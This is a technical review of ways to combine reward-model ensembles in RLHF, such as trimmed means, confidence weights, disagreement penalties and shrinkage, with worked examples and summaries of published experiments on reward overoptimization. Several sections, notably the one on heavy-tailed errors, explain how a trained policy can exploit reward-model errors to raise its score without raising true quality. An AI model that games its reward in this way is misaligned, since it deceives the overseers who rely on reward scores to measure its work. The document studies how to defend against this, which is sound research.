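Suppose a policy has found a style of answer that four of the five reward models overrate, and the scores are 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and −2.0. Only the last score signals a problem. The median and the two-sided trimmed mean are both 3.0, because neither depends on how low that score is. The ordinary mean is 2.04. Dropping the top score before averaging gives 1.75, dropping the top two gives 1.3, and the minimum is −2.0. Upper trimming, which removes only the highest scores, always keeps the lowest score and gives it more weight than the ordinary mean does.

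But low scores can also be wrong. If the −2.0 came from a member that wrongly gave a good answer a low score, the median would be the best of these rules and the minimum the worst. Choosing between them means guessing whether a lone low score is more often correct or mistaken. On random answers it could be either. Heavy optimisation favours answers with high combined scores, so members' errors on those answers are more likely to be overestimates.

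The median does very well if bad errors are rare and independent. Say each member badly overrates an answer 1% of the time, regardless of what the others do. The median of five goes wrong only if at least three of them do so at once, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about once in 100,000 answers. The table shows the same calculation for the other rules. The last column gives the average amount by which each rule lowers the score when the members' errors are normally distributed, measured in standard deviations of a single member's error.

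| Rule for five members | Inflated members needed | How often that happens | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0 |
| Drop the highest | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.29 |
| Drop the top two | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.55 |
| Drop the top three | 4 | 1 in 20 million | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.16 |
| Median | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |

Best-of-n favors answers with inflated scores, so even rare errors matter when there are many answers. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 62% chance that at least one has two or more inflated scores, and about a 1% chance that at least one has three or more. All these figures assume that the members' errors are independent. If the members overrate the same 1% of answers, every rule in the table fails at least 1% of the time.

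### Trimming as a hidden disagreement penalty

The 0.29 in the table comes from the highest of five normal errors, which is 1.16 standard deviations above zero on average. The five errors have an expected sum of zero, so the other four add up to −1.16 on average, or −0.29 each. Trimming therefore lowers scores even when there are no outliers to remove.

For t = 1 there is an exact formula:

T₁ = mean − (highest score − mean) / (k − 1)

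For answer B this is 1.2 − (10 − 1.2)/4 = −1.0, as in the earlier table. The second term is a penalty that grows with the distance between the most optimistic member and the average. It affects the ranking mainly because the members' spread varies between answers. With a spread of 0.2 points an answer loses about 0.06, and with a spread of 2 points it loses about 0.58. Trimming therefore penalises disagreement among the members, even if the developer did not intend it to.

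Dropping the highest score penalizes disagreement more when the outlier is high than when it is low. For example, if five reward models give one answer scores of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4, and another answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, both answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A penalty based on standard deviation or variance would treat them identically, but dropping the highest score lowers the first answer's mean by 1 and the second's by only 0.25.

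Trimming also discards a little information. If errors are normally distributed, the average of the lowest four scores out of five varies about 4% more from answer to answer than the average of all five. This small increase is worth accepting to remove a member that is sometimes wildly wrong, but trimming gains little when the members' errors are close to normal.

### Which of these rules have researchers tested?

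For ensembles of reward models, Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also tried the minimum and found it worse than the others, although it did well in Coste and colleagues' experiments. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as the rules in earlier work on such ensembles. There seems to be no published test of an upper-trimmed mean, which lies between the mean and the minimum because it drops some of the optimistic scores and averages the several that remain. It is also unclear who first proposed dropping optimistic outliers and taking a confidence-weighted average of the rest.

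The most similar method with experimental results comes from reinforcement learning for simulated robots, where a critic is a network that estimates the total reward an agent will collect after taking a given action. Critics learn partly from their own estimates of later steps, so an overestimate at one step spreads to the steps before it. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) objected that taking the minimum is coarse, because the correction can be adjusted only by adding or removing a whole critic, and wasteful, because it ignores every estimate but one.

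In truncated quantile critics, a method from Kuznetsov and colleagues, each of five critics produces 25 numbers that describe the range of total rewards the agent might get. The algorithm pools all 125 numbers, drops the highest (typically ten, or 8%) and trains the critics towards the average and spread of the rest. On five simulated-robot tasks, the method earned more reward than the three earlier algorithms they ran for comparison. On the hardest task, which involves a humanoid body, it averaged 9,540 points, compared with 7,760 for the best of the others.

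The best number to drop varied from 25 of the 125 on one task to ten on three tasks and none on another, and Kuznetsov and colleagues chose it separately for each task. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a way to address this sensitivity by setting the number automatically. A developer who trims reward models would also have to choose t, but without a reliable measure of true reward to guide the choice.

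Kuznetsov and colleagues also compared trimming the highest numbers from the critics' pooled predictions with trimming the same share from each critic before pooling. If one critic overestimates far more than the others, the first method removes mostly that critic's output, while the second leaves most of it in. Pooling first did better on the humanoid task, but trimming first seemed better on a two-legged walking task, so the experiments don't settle whether the method works because it removes a single bad critic's output. Trimming also helped on some tasks with only one critic, so much of what it removes is the upper end of one critic's predicted range of outcomes rather than disagreement between critics.

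A more important difference is that critics keep learning from the rewards the agent receives, while a reward model usually stays fixed as the policy trains against it. If the critics still overrate an action after trimming, the agent tries it and receives less reward than they predicted, and training on that result lowers their estimates. Trimming only has to keep errors under control until new experience corrects them. If a fixed reward model overrates an answer, the policy gives that answer more often and receives the same high score each time, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. With a fixed ensemble and t = 1, the policy has the whole training run to find answers that two members overrate. Success with critics is therefore only weak evidence that trimming would work on reward models.

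Newer work on critics also penalizes disagreement. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) takes the minimum of the critics' estimates and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.2, this raised average reward by 18.5% for one standard algorithm and 18.8% for another across six simulated-robot tasks. It also helped agents that learned only from a fixed set of recorded data. That setting is somewhat closer to a reward model's, but the recorded data still included the actual rewards for the actions.

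### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the largest errors matters as much as their frequency. If errors are normally distributed, a score ten standard deviations too high almost never occurs. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, and a few enormous errors can then dominate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may not protect the true reward.

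Suppose an answer has a 1/x² chance of scoring above x purely through error. About one answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.08. If one in 100,000 of its answers instead scores above a million, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.00015. By using answers further into the tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL penalty. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so their true quality hasn't improved. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

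Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text written by a language model, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of text, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were harder to classify. A search for strings with extreme scores found nothing useful for reward hacking. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points for a KL divergence of 13. These tests measured total scores rather than errors, and covered a tiny part of all possible text. Kwa and colleagues also note that their reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of quality, which real errors probably are not.

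Trimming makes a heavy tail thinner, but the tail remains heavy. In the example above, one member in a million scores an answer above 1,000 by mistake. If five members err independently and the rule drops the highest score, the result can exceed 1,000 only if at least two members make this mistake. That happens about once in 100 billion answers, so best-of-n would almost never encounter it. But the chance of exceeding x still falls only as a power of x, here roughly 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x², so the theorem still applies for every t, including the minimum. Kwa and colleagues point out that a firm upper limit on the scores does rule out the problem, but they warn that limits can have side effects where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

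### When the outlier speaks for a minority

Upper trimming makes sense when a lone high score is probably an error, but in some ensembles such a score reflects a preference that only some people hold. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build ensembles whose members represent different views among the people who labelled the data. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of members that score one above the other equals the share of people who prefer it. If 20% of people prefer a detailed answer to a short one, 20% of the members should score the detailed answer higher.

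Suppose one of five reward models reflects a minority's preferences, and it gives a detailed answer a score of 5 while the other four give it 1. Dropping the top score lowers the mean from 1.8 to 1.0, as if the minority had no opinion. If the minority's model instead scores an answer −3 while the others give it 1, dropping a top score lowers the mean from 0.2 to 0. Trimming therefore removes the minority's approval and gives slightly more weight to its disapproval. This may be acceptable for safety, where a strong objection from a few people can be a good reason to avoid an answer, but it is a poor way to treat differences in taste.

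Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem by not combining the scores. They train a separate policy on each member, then show people several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the members' weights. They also allow extreme members to be removed, based on how often a member disagrees with a randomly chosen person, compared with the best possible single reward model. In a nearly perfectly calibrated ensemble, with a typical error of one percentage point, members whose disagreement rate is more than five times that model's rate plus six percentage points can hold at most a quarter of the total weight. Removing them leaves a typical error of at most 26 percentage points. This guarantee is loose, but it applies to removing members based on their whole record across many comparisons. The upper-trimmed mean instead removes members one answer at a time, and always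 removes the member that scored the answer highest.

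## Weighting members by confidence and penalising disagreement

Trimming drops the highest score whichever member it comes from. If some members are more reliable than others, a developer can use that knowledge by taking a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k, with w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k = 1

Here sᵢ is member i's score and wᵢ is its confidence weight, which should be larger for more reliable members. The weights sum to one so that when all members give the same score, the average equals that score.

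### Weights for independent errors

Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error that averages zero, and the members' errors are independent. If member i's error has standard deviation σᵢ, the error in S has variance

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + w_k²σ_k²

To find the smallest possible variance, imagine moving a tiny amount of weight from member j to member i. The variance changes in proportion to wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ². At the minimum no such move helps, so wσ² must be the same for every member, and therefore

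wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k²)

Statisticians call these inverse-variance weights. For two members with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8. The plain mean has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better member alone. But because the formula squares the standard deviations, it also magnifies errors in estimating them. If a member's estimated standard deviation is half the true value, that member gets four times as much weight as it should relative to the others.

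### Correlated errors and negative weights

Members trained on the same comparisons tend to make similar errors. The covariance matrix Σ records this in a k by k table, with the members' error variances on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair in the other cells. The variance of the combined error is then wᵀΣw, and the weights that minimise it are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 stands for a vector of ones. For independent errors this reduces to the earlier formula.

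Some of these weights can be negative. With two members whose errors have correlation ρ, where member 1 is the more reliable, member 2's weight is negative when ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂. For standard deviations of 1 and 2 the threshold is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so the combined score is

S = s₁ − (s₂ − s₁)/3

Member 2 tends to err in the same direction as member 1, but by more. If it scores an answer three points higher than member 1, then member 1 has probably overrated the answer too, and the formula subtracts one point from member 1's score. In larger ensembles, negative weights usually go to noisy members whose errors closely follow those of better ones.

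This correction is fragile, because if the true correlation were zero, the same weights would give an error variance of 2.2, compared with 1.25 for the plain mean. A policy optimised against the combined score can also raise it by finding answers that member 2 rates badly, whether or not they are good. Developers can avoid both problems by requiring every weight to be zero or more, which in this example gives member 1 all the weight.

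The covariances are also hard to estimate. An ensemble of five members has 15 variances and covariances, and measuring them directly requires answers of known quality, whereas human comparisons only record which answer someone preferred. Even with perfect estimates, weighting can't remove an error that every member shares.

### When a confident member is wrong

The five-member trimming example also shows how much a weighted average depends on the confidence estimates. Answer A is decent, B is bad but gets a 10 from the first member, and D is excellent but only the first member scores it highly. The table gives the inverse-variance averages when the other four members each have an estimated standard deviation of 1.0.

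| First member's estimated standard deviation | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 on B, 0.2 on A and D | 1.1 | −0.9 | 3.1 |

At 0.2, the first member gets 86% of the weight (25/29), and B ranks first by a wide margin. At 5, it gets 1%, and B ranks last, but D drops below A. Only the last row has all three answers in the right order. Confidence weights can produce this order, which none of the trimming rules could, but only if the confidence estimates are right for each answer. Unlike the upper-trimmed mean, a weighted average doesn't limit the damage from one inflated score unless that member's weight is zero.

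A developer can at least check whether the scores are consistent with the stated confidence. If the standard deviations are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum

(s₁ − S)²/σ₁² + (s₂ − S)²/σ₂² + … + (s_k − S)²/σ_k²

should average k − 1, which is 4 for five members. For answer B it is about 417 when the first member's standard deviation is 0.2, and 4.9 when it is 5. A sum of 417 shows that something is badly wrong with the confidence estimates, though it doesn't identify the member at fault.

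### Accuracy and probability as weights

The simplest measure of a member's reliability is its held-out accuracy, which is how often it prefers the same answer as people did in comparisons kept out of training. If members only chose between two answers and erred independently, Bayes' rule would give each a weight of log[p/(1 − p)], where p is its accuracy. A member with 75% accuracy would then get 2.7 times the weight of one with 60%.

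But accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, so a member's weight stays the same for every answer, however strange. Accuracy may also fail to distinguish between members. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models would have received nearly equal weights, although they often picked different answers.

A Bayesian developer would instead weight each member by the probability that it is the correct model, given the data. This is proportional to the member's prior probability multiplied by the probabilities it gave to all the choices people made. The product magnifies small differences. If one member's average loss is just 0.01 lower per comparison than another's, then after 1,000 comparisons it is about 22,000 times as probable (e¹⁰), and the ensemble is in effect a single model. The calculation also assumes that one member is correct, but in practice all of them are approximations,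 and the one that best predicts ordinary choices can still overrate an unusual answer.

### The entropy of a member's ratings

Another approach needs no human labels. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025) and its later version, *ENCORE* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues weighted ten scores by how widely each varied. Each score measured how well an answer followed one safety rule, such as avoiding discrimination or respecting privacy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first rated how well each answer in about 70,000 pairs followed every rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with ten outputs to predict these ratings.

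The entropy H of a rule's ratings is −Σ p log p, summed over the different ratings, where p is the share of answers that received each one. It is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weights are

wᵢ = exp(−Hᵢ/τ) / [exp(−H₁/τ) + … + exp(−H_k/τ)]

with τ set to 2, so a rule with an entropy of 1 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with an entropy of 2. Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with lower entropy agreed with human choices more often. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though each figure rests on only ten rules. It was −0.89 when they tried 20 rules and a smaller rating model.

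On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, Li and colleagues reported 88.5% accuracy with entropy weights and 85.5% with equal weights. Most of that gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. A small network trained to choose the weights reached 86.0%. With a different starting model, entropy weights reached 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. These tests used fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how accurate the weighted score would remain under optimisation.

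The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the measurements. It treats a rule with evenly spread ratings as a random guesser, but a perfect rule that spread its ratings evenly from the worst answer to the best would also have the highest possible entropy. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and a constant rating can't change the ranking. A nearly constant rule could do more harm. If it gave 99% of answers a 1 and a random 1% a 0, its entropy would be only 0.06, so it would have nearly the largest possible weight on the few answers it got wrong.

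The ten rules also measure different things, so the weights determine how much privacy counts relative to discrimination as well as how much to trust each score. The weights are the same for every answer, even one unlike any in the training data.

### A variance the member predicts

A reward model can also be trained to output a standard deviation along with its score, so that each answer can be given its own weight. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built an ensemble of this kind by putting five output layers, or heads, on one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They first trained an ordinary reward model with a single head. Then they randomly assigned each comparison to one of the five new heads, so each head was trained on a different fifth of the data. The training targets for all five heads were based on the first model's predicted probability that people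 would prefer the answer, so every head depended on that model's predictions.

In use, they take the score of the head with the smallest standard deviation as the "nominal" reward, which amounts to giving the most confident head all the weight. They mix it with the lowest score from any head:

reward = λ × (most confident head's score) + (1 − λ) × (lowest score)

The standard deviation is a questionable measure of confidence because of how the heads learn it. During training, each head's output is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss is the squared distance between the draw and the target. Averaged over the draws, this is

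(μ − target)² + σ²

The loss is smallest at σ = 0 however wrong μ is. Yan and colleagues argue that a smaller σ reflects greater confidence because training steadily reduces it, but that makes σ at best a rough sign of how much training the head has had on similar answers. The usual loss for a normal distribution, log σ + (μ − target)²/(2σ²), does tie σ to the error, because it is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. Even then, σ is still a network's output, and on unfamiliar answers it can be as wrong as the score.

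Yan and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 800 steps at six values of λ and tested them on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Compared with the nominal reward alone (λ = 1), they report average relative gains of 2.42% for λ = 0.4 and 2.03% for λ = 0.6, or 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points on the 15 benchmarks scored as accuracy. The largest gain was on the GSM8K word problems, where the policy scored 33.2% before training, 31.5% after training with λ = 1 and 36.2% with λ = 0.4.

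Using the lowest score alone (λ = 0) raised average accuracy by 1.0 points, almost as much as the best mixture, so the benefit seems to come from the minimum, with little sign that the most confident head added anything. Some of the benefit may also come from gentler optimisation, because the lowest of five independent, normally distributed scores varies about a third less from answer to answer than a single score, and so pushes the policy less strongly. Yan and colleagues saw a related effect with random scores. After 200 steps, training on the lowest of the random scores had damaged the policy less than training on a single random score, and a constant reward had damaged it least.

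The mixture gives limited protection against a head that is both confident and wrong. If the first member has the smallest standard deviation on answer B, its score of 10 becomes the nominal reward, and with λ = 0.4 answer B gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = 3.3. Answer A would get about 0.9. The mixture would rank A above B only if λ were below about 0.18.

### Penalising disagreement

Confidence weights depend only on how the members compare with one another. If all five have a standard deviation of 0.2, each gets a weight of one fifth, and the same is true if all five have a standard deviation of 5. Answer B scores 1.2 in both cases, although its score deserves much less trust in the second. A disagreement penalty instead lowers the score of any answer on which the members differ:

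penalised score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (it has no connection with the λ in Yan and colleagues' mixture). The formula needs no separate estimates of confidence, because it uses the spread of the scores as the measure of uncertainty. With λ = 0.5 it gives:

| | Mean | Variance | Penalised score |
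|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.2 | 19.4 | −8.5 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.44 | 0.38 |

The penalty puts A first and B last, and like trimming it undervalues D. It also gives B a score of −8.5, far below the lowest score any member gave it, −1.2. This makes no difference in best-of-n, since B would not be selected either way. In reinforcement learning, a reward of −8.5 pushes the policy away from B and similar answers much harder than −1.2 would.

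The formula can also lower an answer's penalised score when a member rates the answer more highly. With λ = 0.5, this happens once that member's score is more than one point above the mean. If the first member had given D a score of 1.5 instead of 3.5, D's penalised score would have been 0.62 instead of 0.38. An excellent answer can therefore lose because one member correctly gave it a high score.

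The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, avoids this. Either way, five members give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the variance estimated from five scores typically misses the true value by about 70%. Among many answers, some will be penalised too little because the members happen to agree on them, and best-of-n tends to select those answers.

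### Making disputed answers harder to change

*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) uses disagreement to control how far the policy may move and leaves the score unchanged. Its ensemble has ten heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Banerjee and Gopalan first trained the whole model with a single head on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze everything except the heads, which have 20,480 parameters in total. Even though the heads shared the rest of the model, the variance across their ten scores for answers that people had preferred averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Part of this variance could arise because each head may add its own constant to every score for a given prompt, but the heads also disagreed about the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

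Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance σ²(x, y) of its scores. Making an answer more probable then costs more if the members disagree about it. They give the resulting policy as proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp[r(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y))]

This formula can't be exact when σ² differs between answers, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt would change the policy it gives but not which policy is best under the objective. The exact solution first subtracts a constant from the scores, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A high score still generally changes the policy less when the members disagree about it.

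In the experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews by up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). They used σ in place of σ² and trained four policies on each head's score, which gave 40 policies. They trained another 40 with ordinary PPO and adjusted β so that both groups moved equally far from the starting model. A larger reward model judged the results:

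| | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Variance-weighted KL penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The cautious policies were more consistent but lost most of the improvement. Banerjee and Gopalan's theory concerns the risk of ending up worse than the starting model, and by that measure the cautious policies may even have done worse than the ordinary ones. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 27% of the ordinary policies and 39% of the cautious ones would fall below 0.19. Their theorem predicts a lower risk for the cautious method, but it assumes that errors are independent between answers and that a simpler limit applies to how far the policy can move.

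### Shrinking uncertain scores

A variance penalty can grow without limit, so an answer with a very uncertain score can rank below one that is certainly bad. Smith and Winkler's adjustment for the optimizer's curse works differently. It moves an uncertain score towards m, the average quality of answers before anyone has scored them, and never past it. Suppose m is 0 and the standard deviation of true quality is 1:

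| Score | Standard deviation of its error | With a penalty of half the variance | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 0.2 | −2.02 | −1.92 |

The penalty ranks the doubtful 2 below the near-certain −2. Shrinking treats the doubtful answer as roughly average, which is the better guess if its score is almost uninformative about its quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* contains a calculation of the same form as shrinking. In a simplified model where quality and scores are normally distributed around zero, the expected true quality of an answer is its score multiplied by a factor below one that gets smaller as the error variance grows.

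Shrinking also fits neatly with confidence weights. It is the same as adding one more member to the inverse-variance average, whose score is always m and whose variance is the variance of true quality, τ²:

S = (m/τ² + s₁/σ₁² + … + s_k/σ_k²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)

If all five members have a standard deviation of 5 and their errors are independent, answer B now scores 0.2 instead of 1.2. The score now reflects the ensemble's overall uncertainty, which ordinary confidence weights leave out. But this doesn't help when a member is confidently wrong. If the first member's standard deviation is 0.2 and the others' are 1.0, B still scores 8.2.

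Penalising disagreement makes more sense when uncertain answers are likely to be worse than average. That is plausible late in training, after the policy has spent thousands of steps moving towards answers the reward model overrates. A penalty also makes sense when a bad answer does much more harm than a good one does good. Otherwise, a strong penalty mainly discourages the policy from trying anything new.

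### Distance from the training data

A single reward model has no members to disagree, but its score is still less trustworthy on answers unlike those it learned from. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), measure this with the embedding e(x, y), the list of numbers from which the model's final layer computes the score. They estimate uncertainty as

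U(x, y) = b √[e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)]

where b is a constant and M is the sum of eeᵀ over all the training answers, plus a small constant on the diagonal. U is small if the training data contained many answers with similar features. Suppose 1,000 training answers had only one feature and ten had only another, all at strength 1. Leaving out the small constant, a new answer with the first feature would have U = b/√1000, and one with the second would have U = b/√10, which is ten times as large.

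The researchers tested this with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained a policy with PPO and measured how closely each uncertainty estimate followed the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. They also tested the disagreement in two ensembles of three models each:

| Source of uncertainty | Dialogue data | Summarisation data |
|---|---|---|
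| Distance from training data, one 7B model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Disagreement, three 7B models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Disagreement, three 3B models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

A correlation of −0.59 means that the three small models tended to agree more as the gap widened, so a disagreement penalty would have tended to shrink as it became more necessary. Using five small models didn't fix this. The high correlations should be read with some caution, because the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow over a training run. They show that the estimate can warn of overoptimization during training, but not that it can identify the overrated answer among several to the same prompt.

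Used as a penalty on each answer, the distance measure gave a modest improvement. The policy trained with it beat ordinary PPO 33.5% to 27% on dialogue and 50% to 30% on summaries, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and people judged those where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. Zhang, Ton and colleagues argue that such penalties are too pessimistic because they take the worst case for every answer separately. If one answer is overrated only when a weight in the final layer is too high, and another only when the same weight is too low, they can't both be overrated for that reason, yet both are penalised. Their method, AdvPO, finds the one set of final-layer weights, within a plausible range, that is worst for the policy as a whole. It beat ordinary PPO 75% to 18% on summaries. Much of that advantage came from a second feature, which compares the policy's answers with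 good reference answers. The full method beat a version without this feature 74% to 17%.

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies a similar idea to best-of-n. The researchers took the internal activations of a frozen reward model and trained a second, smaller network to predict them on ordinary answers. On unfamiliar answers the predictions are usually worse, so the prediction error serves as a penalty:

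cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)²

They trained the predictor only on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K questions. Then they tested it on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing the best of 512:

| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
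|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the reward model had peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers, so the penalty both prevented the decline and slightly improved on that peak. On the other two sets, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and picking the most typical answer worked best.

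Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer on a line in a set format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without that line first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Discarding answers in the wrong format might have achieved part of the gain.

A larger predictor had about half the prediction error on its training task but chose correct answers slightly less often. The researchers suggest that it had become too good at predicting unfamiliar answers as well. Using a random network's activations as the target also worked much less well, with at most 74.9% correct on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for the original target in the same tests. The method therefore depends on which features the reward model has learned, and it can't detect a flaw that those features don't capture.

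Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which is only indirectly related to whether its score is wrong. Penalising that distance lowers the score of an excellent answer in an unusual style, but may leave a padded answer's score unchanged if the training data contained many long answers, even if the reward model learned from that data to overrate length.

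## Experiments in which cautious aggregation helped

The main evidence for cautious aggregation comes from Coste and colleagues, who repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles in 2023. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human choices, and their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled each pair. The researchers used two versions of the data, one with the original labels and one with 25% of them reversed.

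The researchers then trained ensembles of five reward models from different random seeds, with members of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They tested three aggregation rules: the mean, the minimum, and a disagreement penalty (the mean minus λ times the variance). For comparison, they also optimised the policy against each member alone and averaged the five results.

### Best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers

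Drawing 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took about 700 GPU hours. One batch was enough to estimate the result for every smaller n as well. Suppose a prompt has N answers, sorted from the lowest combined score to the highest. If someone draws n of them at random, the answer in position i is the best of the draw with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's gold score by this probability gives the expected gold score of best-of-n.

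With 44-million-parameter members, all three rules ended about 30% above the single models when the labels were clean, and about 75% above them when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized with noisy labels. The clean-label test is weak evidence about preventing overoptimization, because even single models rarely showed a decline at these values of n. Coste and colleagues used noisy labels partly to make overoptimization visible.

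The percentages look more impressive than they should, because they depend on where the gold score's zero lies, which is arbitrary. Win rates are easier to interpret. They give the share of comparisons in which the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt. With 25% label noise they were:

| | Mean | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M members | 57.7% | 61.3% |
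| Best-of-n, 44M members | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B members | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7M members | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3B members | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter members, the minimum won 58.3% of comparisons, so all three rules were within half a point of each other. Most of the benefit came from having five models, and cautious aggregation added very little. In reinforcement learning, the mean of the smallest models was hardly better than a single model, while the disagreement penalty was clearly better. A likely reason is that best-of-n can only pick from answers the original policy writes, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers it would almost never have written.

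### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the reinforcement-learning runs of 3,000 PPO steps, taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization without a KL penalty but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, with the small KL penalty and noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level. The ensembles also kept their advantage over single models when the researchers reversed 35% of the labels.

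The members' disagreement during training suggests why the penalty helped. When the policy was trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a disagreement penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%. This would be expected if the policy trained on the mean was finding answers that some members overrated and others didn't.

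Picking the best member of the ensemble in advance would have been difficult. In one set of runs, the reward model with the highest validation loss wasn't overoptimized, while some with lower losses were.

Larger reward models and more comparisons also improved the results, and ensembles added to both gains. The choice of λ mattered little within a reasonable range, although λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n.

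### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* offers a theoretical reason to link λ to the KL penalty. If β is the weight of the KL penalty and the members count equally, the paper's cautious score is

−β log [(exp(−s₁/β) + … + exp(−s_k/β)) / k]

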